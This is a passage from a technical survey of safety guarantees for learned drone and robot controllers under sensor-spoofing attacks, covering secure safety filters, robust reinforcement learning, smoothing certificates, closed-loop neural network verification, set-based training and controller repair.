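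The second sensor therefore doesn't improve the worst case. If the real drone starts at 1 m and the phantom at −1 m, no controller can guarantee more than five seconds of safety, the same limit as with a single spoofed sensor. A third sensor removes the limit, because two of the three readings always agree on the true position.

Several false sensors can create more candidate states than the attacker planned. In their 2024 paper, Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle on a plane with the same eight readings as the drone above, three of them false. The attacker simulated one phantom, but the reconstruction found four possible states. The x and y motions are independent, so the phantom's x motion could also be paired with the true y motion, and vice versa. The filter kept both the real vehicle and the phantom within the position and speed limits.

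### Tests on a drone

Tan and colleagues extended the method to noisy sensors for their 2025 drone tests. Their software accepts a group of sensors if some state matches all the group's readings to within a noise limit. Each candidate then becomes a small box of states instead of a single point, and the filter adds a margin that covers the whole box.

They did not model the quadrotor's tilt or its motors. A standard autopilot takes velocity commands and handles those details, so they used a linear model of horizontal motion in which the velocity approaches the commanded value with a fixed time constant. The model has four state variables and runs 20 times a second. The software received two copies each of the two positions and two velocities. (The equation printed in the paper has only six readings, with a single y-position. That would not be enough, so it is probably a misprint.)

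The drone flew between the corners of a square just inside its limits, first with an ordinary safety filter, then with one copy of the x-position falsified, and finally with the secure filter switched on. The table gives the size of each attack and the result under the ordinary filter. Distances are in metres, the autopilot's unit.

| False x-position | Simulation, limits ±6 | Real flight, limits ±3 |
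|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 2: left the square | 2.5: left the square |
| True value plus random noise | standard deviation 0.5: stayed inside | standard deviation 0.75: stayed inside |
| True value times a constant | 0.2: left the square | 0.25: left the square |
| True value plus a constant | 0.5: stayed inside | 1.5: left the square |

The shift was three times as large in the real flight as in the simulation, and the square was half as wide, so the difference in the last row doesn't show that real drones are more vulnerable than simulated ones.

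After each violation, the secure filter brought the drone back inside the limit, and the drone continued its circuit. The barrier condition explains why the drone returned. For the one-axis drone, B(x⁺) ≥ 0.5B(x) means a drone 0.4 m beyond the limit can be at most 0.2 m beyond it one step later.

With the constant shift, however, the real drone no longer used the full width on the right. A shifted position moves at the same speed as the true one, so it agrees with the velocity readings and the software cannot rule it out. The drone therefore has to stay left of 1.5 to keep both x and x + 1.5 below 3. The software can rule out a constant or scaled position as soon as the drone moves, because that position doesn't change at the speed the velocity readings show.

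### What the tests leave open

The attacks took place in software, between the autopilot's state estimator and the computer running the filter. The drone carried a second flight controller with its own sensors, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first. Two real sets would have different errors, making false readings harder to recognise. Tan and colleagues leave independent estimators and physical attacks to future work.

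A physical attack may also corrupt more than one of the eight readings. Two satellite-navigation receivers on the same drone pick up the same signals, so one transmitter sending fake signals could spoof both. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how falsified GPS data can make a Kalman filter accept a biased measurement, so that its estimate drifts from the true state. The filter's position and velocity estimates could then both be wrong and still agree with each other. The number s has to count every reading that one attack can change, and the guarantee for these tests covers only one corrupted reading.

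The linear model also depends on the autopilot following velocity commands correctly. In the tests, the autopilot kept its own correct estimate. An attack on the sensors used for that estimate could make the drone respond differently from the model's predictions, and the filter's calculations would no longer apply.

The theorem assumes that the filter always has a solution, which is hard to check in advance. When the filter had no solution, Tan and colleagues commanded zero velocity. This is sensible for a hovering drone in a fenced area, but it hasn't been proven safe. At 1.99 m, the one-axis drone can still drift over the limit with u = 0, and a fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in the air.

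### Nonlinear motion and larger sets of sensors

In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the method to nonlinear systems. They prove that the filter always has a solution if the model is exact, the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors, and the barrier function is valid for the true state. With fewer sensors, or a model with bounded errors, they have to assume that a solution exists.

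A simulated vehicle had five different sensors, which measured its x-position, y-position, heading, and distance and direction from a fixed point. Any three of these measurements determine its state, except when it stands still or keeps moving exactly horizontally or vertically. A vehicle can therefore use different kinds of sensors instead of duplicates, which may also make it harder for one attack to spoof them all.

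The attacker falsified both position readings. The real vehicle started with a heading of −0.1 radians and the phantom with +0.1. Without the secure filter, the phantom followed the planned path while the real vehicle left its permitted band. The filter kept the real vehicle inside the band and changed commands only near the edge.

The number of groups to check rises quickly with the number of sensors. There are 8 groups for one false sensor out of eight, 56 for three out of eight, 15,504 for five out of twenty and about 850 million for ten out of forty. No known method is fast for every system, because the general problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the logic puzzles that make network verification difficult.

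Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that finds the state with the smallest total disagreement across all sensors, rather than the state that disagrees with the fewest sensors. But it can fail where the exact method succeeds. Suppose that one sensor reports 10x and two others report x. If the first reading is false, changing the estimate of x to match it removes more disagreement than it adds at the other two sensors, so the method accepts the false reading. Rescaling the sensors fixes this example, but not every case.

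Another method splits the motion into independent parts and takes a majority vote among the sensors that measure each part. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) point out that the vote can produce a false state when too few correct sensors measure some part. They instead calculate a cautious bound on the barrier condition without listing all the candidate states. This is faster, but it can change the policy's command more than necessary.

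### Attack detection and laser scans

An attack detector compares readings with what the sensors should report and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. It has to tolerate ordinary disturbances, so an attacker can avoid an alarm by keeping false readings within that tolerance. For the one-axis drone, the wind can cause 0.02 m of unexplained movement per step. If the wind pushes the drone 0.02 m one way at every step, the attacker can make the reading move 0.02 m the other way each time. After five seconds the reading is wrong by 2 m, and the detector has not raised an alarm.

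Detectors can cover attacks that the secure filter does not. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a real-time monitor that looks for altered messages, replayed commands and floods of fake traffic as well as false sensor data. The paper notes that several earlier studies did not evaluate their methods on physical drones in real time.

Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, detect attacks by checking how quickly the system is approaching the edge of the safe set, instead of looking for unusual readings. If the approach is too fast, a safe controller takes over. They prove that the detector catches every attack that could push the system out of the set, although it may also raise false alarms. However, their attacker controls the motors, not the sensors, and the detector needs the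 true state. A spoofed position could make a drone near the edge appear far from it.

A sensor that observes the surroundings can settle a disagreement between two position readings. One such sensor is LiDAR, which uses laser beams to measure the distance to nearby objects in many directions. In *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculate several state estimates from different groups of sensors. For each estimate, they use a map to work out what the LiDAR should measure from that position, and they discard the estimate if it conflicts with the actual scan. If the one-axis drone had a wall at 2 m, a correct scan would show whether the wall was 0.1 m or 3.9 m away.

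The attacker can also spoof the LiDAR, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the false points fit within a sector of about 8 degrees. Their software removes one sector at a time and checks whether the rest of the scan matches the map. In a simulated city, their delivery drone avoided the obstacles, while a baseline controller crashed. The guarantee is probabilistic because the sensor noise has no fixed limit. The method needs an accurate map and distinctive surroundings, and a better spoofer might affect a wider sector.

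### Adding the filter to a learned policy

Like other safety filters, the secure filter works with any policy, learned or not. Tan and colleagues tested it with a controller that flies the drone between fixed points and report no flights with a learned policy.

Adapting the filter to a racing drone would take more work. Its linear model takes velocity commands, but Swift's policy and the Delft policy issue other commands, so the filter would need a nonlinear model of how the drone responds to those. For the Delft policy, the filter would also have to find a solution 500 times a second instead of 20.

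## Settling for a probability when the policy is too large to prove safe

The secure filter needs a model of how the drone responds to commands, and network verifiers need a policy that they can bound. Some policies meet neither condition. Whatever the policy's size, engineers can still run it in a simulator thousands of times and use the results to put an upper bound on the average penalty per flight or the probability of a crash.

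### Limiting the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning models the task as a constrained Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and commands, the probability of each next state, and a reward and a cost for every step. Let V_r(π) be the average total reward of policy π, and V_c(π) its average total cost. Both totals multiply the value at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Training looks for the policy with

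the highest V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the permitted average cost. A common approach replaces the limit with a price λ per unit of cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ).

The algorithm needs only simulated flights. It improves the policy using the current weight on the cost, then raises the weight if the average cost is above κ or lowers it if the average cost is below κ, and repeats.

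If a crash has a cost of 1 and κ is 0.01, the limit permits a crash on about one flight in a hundred, and using that allowance can raise a policy's score. Suppose one racing policy crashes on 0.5 percent of flights and a faster one on 10 percent. A drone that randomly picks the faster policy for one flight in 19 crashes on 1 percent of flights, which is within the limit, and scores better than it would with the slower policy alone. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that when some forbidden policy would score higher, the best permitted policy uses its whole allowance, provided that it may randomise in this way.

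Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and ten commands a second, a crash after one minute counts 0.0024 times as much as an immediate one, so a policy that crashed after exactly one minute on every flight would still satisfy a limit of κ = 0.01.

### Attacks on policies trained this way

Liu and colleagues attacked policies that had learned to keep safety violations low. Two of the tasks used a simulated drone, and the attacker could shift each number in the drone's observation by up to 0.025 at every step. In the first task, the drone earns reward for flying fast between two boundaries, and crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit counts as a violation. In the second, it earns reward for flying in a circle but has to stay inside a region smaller than that circle.

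The simplest of the five attacks shifts the readings at random. Another picks the shift that changes the command most, and an adaptive version does so only in states where the predicted future cost is high. The remaining two use critics, which are networks that predict the total future cost or reward of a command. One looks for the false reading that leads to the command with the highest predicted cost, and the other does the same for predicted reward.

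An attack that raises the drone's reward can also make it break its safety limits, because the drone could always have earned more by breaking them. An operator who watches only the reward may not notice anything wrong.

The table gives the average cost per episode for the drone tasks.

| Task and training | No attack | Largest change in command, risky states only | Highest predicted cost | Highest predicted reward |
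|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, ordinary | 0.0 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Run, with random noise | 0.0 | 31.4 | 0.04 | 33.3 |
| Run, against the cost attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Run, against the reward attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Circle, ordinary | 4.6 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Circle, against the cost attack | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Circle, against the reward attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

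In the first row, a policy that had no violations without an attack reached a cost of 79 under attack, with almost no variation between episodes. Its reward barely changed, going from 346 to 340 under the cost attack and to 359 under the reward attack.

The last two rows for each task come from adversarial training, in which the policy learns from flights that are under attack. Liu and colleagues increase the size of the attack gradually, because a strong attack at the start can stop the policy from learning anything. This training made the strongest attacks much less harmful, but the drones also flew worse. On the circle task, their reward without an attack fell from 707 to between 310 and 358.

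In theory, a policy that keeps its average cost below κ under the most costly attack also stays below it under every other attack of the same size. The table shows that the experiments did not find the most costly attack. On the first task, the policy trained against the cost attack had a cost of 3.0 under that attack but 13.5 under the reward attack. For the policy trained with random noise, the cost attack seemed almost harmless, while two other attacks caused costs above 30. On the circle task, the reward attack cut the ordinary policy's reward from 707 to 122, although leaving the readings unchanged would have kept it at 707. The critic's predictions were probably far off. The worst-case cost could therefore be higher than any in the table.

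### The state-adversarial decision process

Huan Zhang (who did not lead the LiDAR study), Chen and colleagues (2020) had already formally defined this kind of attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial decision process is an ordinary decision process with one addition, a set B(s) of states that the attacker may report in place of each true state s. The policy chooses its command based on the reported state, but the aircraft moves from its true state.

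For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack is an ordinary decision problem in which the attacker chooses the sensor reports. Finding the best policy under attack is harder. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best policy for true readings gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can make every choice wrong. A policy that ignores the reports and acts at random still gets some reward. They also prove that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state, at least among policies that use only the current report.

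They therefore aim for a policy whose commands change little. Let D be the largest change that an allowed false report can make to the probability of any set of commands. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack lowers the average total reward by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step. During training, a penalty called a regulariser discourages large changes in the command. For policies that output an average command plus random variation, it is the largest squared change in the average command that a false report can cause, relative to the size of the variation. The training program either bounds this change with methods like CROWN or searches for it.

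The theorem gives only a very loose link between steady commands and performance. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can never exceed 100, but the bound multiplies D by about 19,800, so it is useful only if D is below about 0.005. Liu and colleagues' limit on cost has the same problem. If D is 0.01 and a step costs at most 1, their formula adds about 980 to κ, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The regulariser also applies only at the states visited in training, whereas the theorem needs the largest change over all states.

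The regulariser nevertheless worked well in experiments. Under the strongest of five attacks, a simulated humanoid robot's reward fell from 5,271 to 884 with an ordinary policy, but only from 6,624 to 6,074 with a policy trained using one version of the regulariser. A simple form of adversarial training left the robot with a reward below 250 even without an attack. On the video game Pong, one regularised policy kept its perfect score under attack, but the verifier could not prove that any of its actions would stay the same.

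*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker as well as the policy. It trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improves. This should make the tests stronger, but they still don't prove that the policy is safe.

### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

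Test flights would be more informative if the policy's readings had nearly the same distribution with and without an attack. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) makes the two distributions overlap by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it. If the attack is small compared with σ, most of the noisy readings could also have occurred without an attack, so the policy's survival rate cannot change much.

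They measure the attack by its total size B over the whole flight, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts. A single reading shifted by 0.4 gives B = 0.4, and so do 1,600 readings shifted by 0.01 each. Let p be the probability that the noisy policy survives a flight without an attack, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Under any attack of total size B, the probability of survival is at least

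Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The formula is easiest to derive for an attacker who fixes every shift before take-off:

1. For each number that the policy receives, take the difference from the true reading, and string all these differences together into one long vector η. Without an attack, η is pure noise centred on zero. With an attack, its centre lies a distance B away.
2. Some values of η lead to survival. Their total probability without an attack is p, but nobody knows which values they are, so assume that they are the ones the attack makes rarest.
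3. The attack changes the likelihood of each η by a factor that depends only on how far η lies in the direction of the attack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the worst case is therefore a flight that survives exactly when this distance is below some threshold.
4. Without an attack, the distance has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p). With the attack, the mean is B, and the probability of staying below the threshold becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

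For example, take p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, which gives Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33. An attack with B = 0.2 lowers this by 1, so the guaranteed survival rate is Φ(1.33) = 0.91. With B = 0.4, the rate falls to 0.63. If the attacker shifts each of 1,000 readings by 0.02, B is 0.02 × √1000, or 0.63, and the rate falls to 0.20.

### An attacker who reacts during the flight

The derivation fails if the attacker can watch the drone and choose each shift in response. Suppose the attacker leaves the first reading alone, then uses all of B on the second reading if the noise in the first happens to push the drone towards a wall, and otherwise does nothing. The second shift then depends on the noise in the first reading, so η is no longer the original distribution with its centre moved, and step 3 does not apply.

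Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing shifts at random, then work backward from the end of the flight. Once the history up to some step is fixed, only the total size of the remaining shifts matters, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. The attacker could therefore use all that remains of B at that step without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating the argument moves all of B into the first number of the first reading. That attack doesn't react to anything during the flight, so the simple derivation covers it.

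The proof allows the attacker to know all the past noise but not the noise in the next reading. An aircraft that relied on the guarantee would therefore need random numbers the attacker cannot predict, and would have to add them to the readings after any point where the attacker could alter them.

### How many flights the estimate needs

Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers estimate it from simulated flights and put a lower confidence limit into the formula. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95 percent confidence. The table shows how this affects the example with σ = 0.2.

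| Evidence about p | No attack | B = 0.2 | B = 0.4 | B = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p known to be 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 of 10,000 flights survived | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 99 of 100 flights survived | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| All 10,000 flights survived | 0.9997 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Guaranteeing a high survival rate requires many more flights. To guarantee 99.9 percent survival against an attack with B = σ, engineers would need about 139,000 flights without a failure. For B = 2σ, they would need about 17 million.

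The same formula can certify survival and also give a lower limit on the average total reward under attack, called a certified return. Engineers compute this limit by applying the formula to the probability that the total reward exceeds each possible value and adding up the results.

### Why long flights are a problem

If an attacker can shift every number the policy receives by ε, B grows with the square root of how many numbers it receives. The Delft racing policy receives 24 numbers 500 times a second, or nearly 200,000 over its winning run of 16.56 seconds. With p = 0.99, a guarantee of 90 percent survival over that run would cover shifts of at most σ/427 in each number, so the policy would have to fly well with noise more than 400 times as large as the attack.

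The formula can greatly underestimate safety, as the one-axis drone shows. The drone is provably safe forever with reading errors of up to 0.3 m. Over one minute, it receives 600 readings, so B is 7.3 m. Guaranteeing 90 percent survival from p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7 m. That much noise would put the drone more than 2 m from its target about a fifth of the time even without an attack, so p could not be close to 0.99.

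The formula is so cautious because it uses no information about the aircraft. Kumar and colleagues show that it cannot be improved without such information. They do this by constructing a one-step game whose outcome depends entirely on the first number the policy receives. The one-axis drone is very different from this game, because each command shrinks the effect of earlier errors by 10 percent. A total budget B therefore suits a brief attack, such as a few badly wrong readings, much better than a small falsification that lasts the whole flight.

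### Certificates on games and control tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on two simple control tasks and two video games. In Cartpole, the policy balances a pole on a cart, and in Mountain Car it has 999 steps to drive a car to its destination. The games were Freeway, cut off after 250 steps, and a one-goal version of Pong that typically lasts about 100 steps. The game policies received images of 84 by 84 pixels.

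On Cartpole and the short version of Pong, the noisy policy's certified score was higher than the score an ordinary policy achieved under a real attack, so the guarantee was useful on these tasks. The noisy policies scored much higher under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certified scores were too low or the attack was too weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one side scores 21 points. In the formula's worst case, one false image can ruin every later point, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the one before. An attacker needs a larger B to affect more points, but the policy cannot tolerate a matching increase in noise.

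*CROP*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), gives a closely related bound for an attacker who can shift each observation by a Euclidean distance of up to ε over H steps. B is then at most ε√H, so the same formula converts percentiles of the score without an attack into lower bounds on percentiles under attack. If ε√H is twice σ, the median score under attack is at least the 2.3rd percentile of the score without an attack. To guarantee a score on half of the attacked flights, the policy must therefore reach it on nearly 98 percent of flights without an attack. Wu and colleagues treat the shifts as a fixed sequence, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same result for an attacker who reacts during the flight.

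A second method in *CROP* avoids the √H. At every step, it averages the network's predictions over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. These averages change slowly as the observation changes, so the program can calculate how large a shift would change the action. The program then follows every sequence of actions that shifts of size ε could cause, as in the tree of flights by Krish and colleagues, and finds the lowest total score among them.

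On Freeway, this lower limit matched the score under a real attack over a wide range of ε, so it was often exact. On Pong, it was useful only for small attacks. The search works only with a short list of possible actions and an environment without randomness, so it can't be used for a drone with continuous motor commands in gusty wind. The limit also depends on averages estimated from samples, and on a range of network outputs that Wu and colleagues estimated from a finite set of states.

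### From the simulator to the aircraft

A smoothing certificate applies only to the policy with its noise, so it no longer holds if engineers switch the noise off in flight because the aircraft handles better without it. A larger σ covers a larger attack but usually lowers p. The method fails against a fully spoofed sensor at any practical σ, because nothing limits B.

The certificate is also specific to the simulator in which the flights took place. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) describes how policies can fail on real robots because simulated motion differs from real motion. The formula does not account for this difference, and p depends on the crash rate, which the Delft simulator reproduced less accurately than lap times.

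Real flights would remove the simulator's errors, but few teams can fly thousands of them. The Delft team flew its most reliable network 43 times. If a noisy policy survived that many flights without a crash, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that p is at least 0.93, and the guaranteed survival rate against an attack with B = σ would be 69 percent.

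## Why deep policies resist proof, and training them to be provable

Some policies that nobody has proved safe are quite small. Sasaki and colleagues report that no network in the 2026 closed-loop competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and neither champion racing policy exceeds those neuron and layer counts. The table compares the racing policies with three competition networks and with a newer quadrotor policy from *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026).

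| Policy | Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Commands per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition model car | 4 | 500 | 5 | proved over 10 seconds |
| Competition quadrotor | 12 | 64, 64, 64 | 10 | proved over 5 seconds |
| Competition spacecraft | 4 | 256, 256 | 1 | no proof |
| Swift | 31 | 128, 128 | up to 125 | flown |
| Delft racing drone | 24 | 64, 64, 64 | 500 | flown |
| Newer quadrotor policy | 187 | 512 per layer | 50 | simulated |

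Three tools verified the model car's network, which has more hidden units than either racing policy. The racing policies stand out for their number of inputs and their command rates.

Some aircraft need even smaller networks. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) uses 14 inputs and two hidden layers of 8 to 128 units. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) tests quadrotor networks with only 2 to 32 units in each of two hidden layers, and includes real flights. Policies that fly from camera images take far more inputs. The drone in *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) has a camera that records changes in brightness, and its network processes about 34,000 pixels 50 times a second.

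### How the difficulty grows

A ReLU unit is unstable if its sum could have either sign. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases to check, and false readings make more units unstable. Suppose a unit has 12 inputs, each with weight 0.5, and the attacker can shift each input by 0.05. The sum can then move by 0.3 either way, so the unit is unstable whenever its normal value lies within 0.3 of zero. With 24 such inputs, that range doubles. Cases also multiply over time, so ten unstable units at each of 50 steps allow up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations over a flight. Tools avoid this by merging the cases after each step, which makes the computed set of reachable states looser.

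Dividing the states into smaller boxes similarly takes more computation. For the competition quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided each position range into eight and one velocity range into two, which made 1,024 boxes. If the six angles and rotation rates could also vary, instead of starting at exactly zero, and each range needed halving, there would be 64 times as many boxes. At the same speed, the proof would take two and a half days instead of about an hour.

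An attacker who can shift each input separately also removes useful links between inputs. Swift's 31 inputs all follow from the drone's state, the next gate and the previous command, so with true readings they cannot vary independently. Halving each of 31 independent ranges gives about 2 billion boxes, and halving each of 187 gives about 2 × 10⁵⁶.

Frequent commands are a problem because the tool approximates again at each one. Some of the error shrinks when commands are closer together. In the box calculation for the one-axis drone, each command multiplies the deviation by about 1.1 at ten commands a second and by about 1.01 at a hundred, so the growth per second is nearly the same. Other errors do not shrink, such as the extra volume a tool adds when it merges unknowns into a box. If merging enlarges the set by 0.5 percent at each command, 50 commands enlarge it by 28 percent, but the Delft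 drone's 2,500 commands in five seconds would enlarge it by a factor of about 260,000.

Memory increases the number of variables that a verifier has to track. If a quadrotor policy receives its last four readings of 12 numbers each, the next command depends on the current state and three stored readings, or 48 variables. Recurrent networks carry internal numbers from one step to the next, and the verifier has to bound those as well. The competition includes no networks with memory, but *RAPTOR* (2025) tested a recurrent policy on nine real quadrotors that it had not been trained on. The recurrent policy in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) succeeded on 21 of 25 real flights, despite losing 31 percent of its video frames. A proof for that drone would also have to cover every pattern of lost frames.

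The way reinforcement learning shapes a policy adds another difficulty. A racing policy tends to switch between full power one way and full power the other, because this is usually the fastest way to move with limited motors. Suppose the network computes a number z, and the motors limit the command to between −1 and 1. If z can lie anywhere from −L to L, with L at least 1, then the closest pair of parallel lines that enclose the command are

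2(L − 1)/(L + 1)

apart. The gap is zero for L = 1, but for L = 9 it is 1.6, out of a full range of 2. A steep policy can reach L = 9 with a small attack. For example, if z is 30 times the reading, a reading of zero with an error of up to 0.3 is enough. The verifier then learns almost nothing about the command just as the policy switches direction.

### Limits of principle and limits of tools

Better tools won't remove all of the difficulty. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, and closed loops can be harder still. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, which means no algorithm can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs. These results concern the hardest cases, so they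 don't rule out a proof for a particular drone, and engineers can still choose a policy that is easier to verify.

Other difficulties come from current tools, as a case study of a very small network shows. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) models a centimetre-scale glider based on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The glider's network has six inputs and 11 hidden units. It shifts the glider's centre of mass twice a second to follow a straight, sloping path. The researchers trained the network to copy a conventional controller from 216 recorded commands. They trained a second version against small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs.

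Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the glider eventually comes close to the path and stays there. No available tool could handle that claim with the glider's equations of motion, so they checked two simpler ones. The first, about the network alone, was that it always pitches the glider down beyond some distance above the path. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, gave a distance of 46 for the ordinary network and 30 for the adversarially trained one. The corresponding distance below the path was 42 for both. The training flights covered only about 41 of the same units horizontally, and Kessler and colleagues consider guarantees this wide useless in practice.

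Adversarial training made the network only slightly steadier, raising the share of training points that passed a stability test from 17.0 to 23.9 percent. The test allowed each reading, scaled from 0 to 1, to be wrong by up to 0.001 and required the scaled command to change by no more than 0.01.

For the second claim, they used CORA to follow the closed loop for 20 seconds. The adversarially trained glider provably finished within 2 units of the path, while the proof failed for the ordinary one. The difference may be partly because the adversarially trained network copied the original controller better. The proof covers a range of starting heights, but only one exact starting value for each of the other five state variables.

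Most of this difficulty came from the aerodynamics, because the network was so small. The full equations have so many nonlinear terms that CORA could not process their derivatives. Even after the researchers simplified the equations, the reachable set grew exponentially unless they divided the starting heights into pieces and used time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some calculations took more than eight hours. Faster ways of approximating the derivatives could help, but the computation would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs divided.

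### Training on whole sets of readings

Ordinary adversarial training uses one false reading at a time, whereas a verifier has to bound the effect of all of them together. Set-based training uses the verifier's kind of calculation during training. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced it for neural networks in general, and Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to control. Their program repeats these steps:

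1. Surround the true state with a box of radius ε, which contains every reading the attacker could send.
2. Carry the box through the policy as a zonotope, which gives a set certain to contain every possible command.
3. Apply the command at the centre of this set to the simulated system and record the reward.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the predicted reward of the central command and to shrink the set of commands.

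The penalty in step 4 grows with the logarithm of the set's width. Training shrinks a computed over-approximation, so it can reduce both the policy's real sensitivity to false readings and the looseness of the calculation.

The 2026 competition directly compared two networks, one from ordinary reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training. Both had two hidden layers of 64 units. Each had to steer a robot with four state variables around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds.

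| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds, 640 pieces | 22 seconds, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 seconds, 225 pieces |

CORA's time fell by a factor of about 180, and CROWN-Reach's by a factor of six. CORA may have sped up more because it uses sets similar to those used in training. But the second network was also easier for the other tools, which use different methods, so the benefit does not depend on one tool's method.

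The competition assumed exact readings, but Wendl and colleagues also tested policies when every state variable could be misreported by up to ε at every step. They calculated a guaranteed minimum for the total reward, and their policies remained verifiable for values of ε up to nine times as large as with the other training methods. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, a policy trained with ε = 0.1 was still verifiable at 0.15. Adversarial training helped policies withstand the attacks they had trained on but did not improve the guaranteed minimum.

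Set-based training trades some performance for robustness. The most robust quadrotor policy flies more slowly and reaches its target later, and such policies can score below ordinary ones when false readings are small or absent. The simplest version of the method also takes 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train. Slower flight is probably acceptable for a survey drone in return for a proof, but it would make a racing drone much less useful.

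The policies in these tests had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Wendl and colleagues also trained a more complicated simulated robot. It did better under attack, but no existing tool could verify its closed loop. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains with exact output sets instead of over-approximations. It leaves recurrent networks and the convolutional networks commonly used for images to future work.

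### Repairing a policy when the proof fails

Even after set-based training, a policy may fail the final proof. Engineers can retrain it, but retraining may change its behavior everywhere and create new failures. Kresse and colleagues designed a method, ReachECO, to change only the commands that block the proof.

It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and issue one command in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks that convert exactly into circuits of small lookup tables, so the verifier can read off the command for each cell without bounding any neurons. The repair works as follows:

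1. Follow the reachable set forward until some part of it could become unsafe in the next step.
2. Search for another command that would keep that part safe.
3. If there is none, go back a step and look for a command that leaves a safe choice afterwards, going back further if necessary.
4. Choose one command for each affected cell so that all the requirements found so far hold, keeping close to the original policy.
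5. Resume the verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Going back is essential for anything with momentum, because a drone already too close to a wall to stop has no safe command left. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any repaired controller it returns is safe in the model. The procedure may stop without finding a repair.

The first test was a car following another car, a system with two state variables. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took an average of 19 seconds when given only the states that count as a collision and full braking as the alternative command. The repairs changed about 13 percent of the cells, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A method based on retraining also produced proofs, but it changed 97 percent of the cells and needed to know in advance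 which states make a collision unavoidable.

The second test was a version of the spacecraft docking problem that no competition tool had solved. Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers of their own and proved that each reaches the dock safely, from a larger set of starting states than the competition's. The calculations took 15 to 65 minutes and covered more than 850 steps. One controller needed no repair, and another needed changes to five cells. The third, which had failed on about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting set, needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of its total. No controller lost reward. The competition's own problem remains open because its conventional neural network has not been proved safe.

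The third test was a car steering around obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the repair may have prevented rare collisions, or it may only have compensated for a loose calculation.

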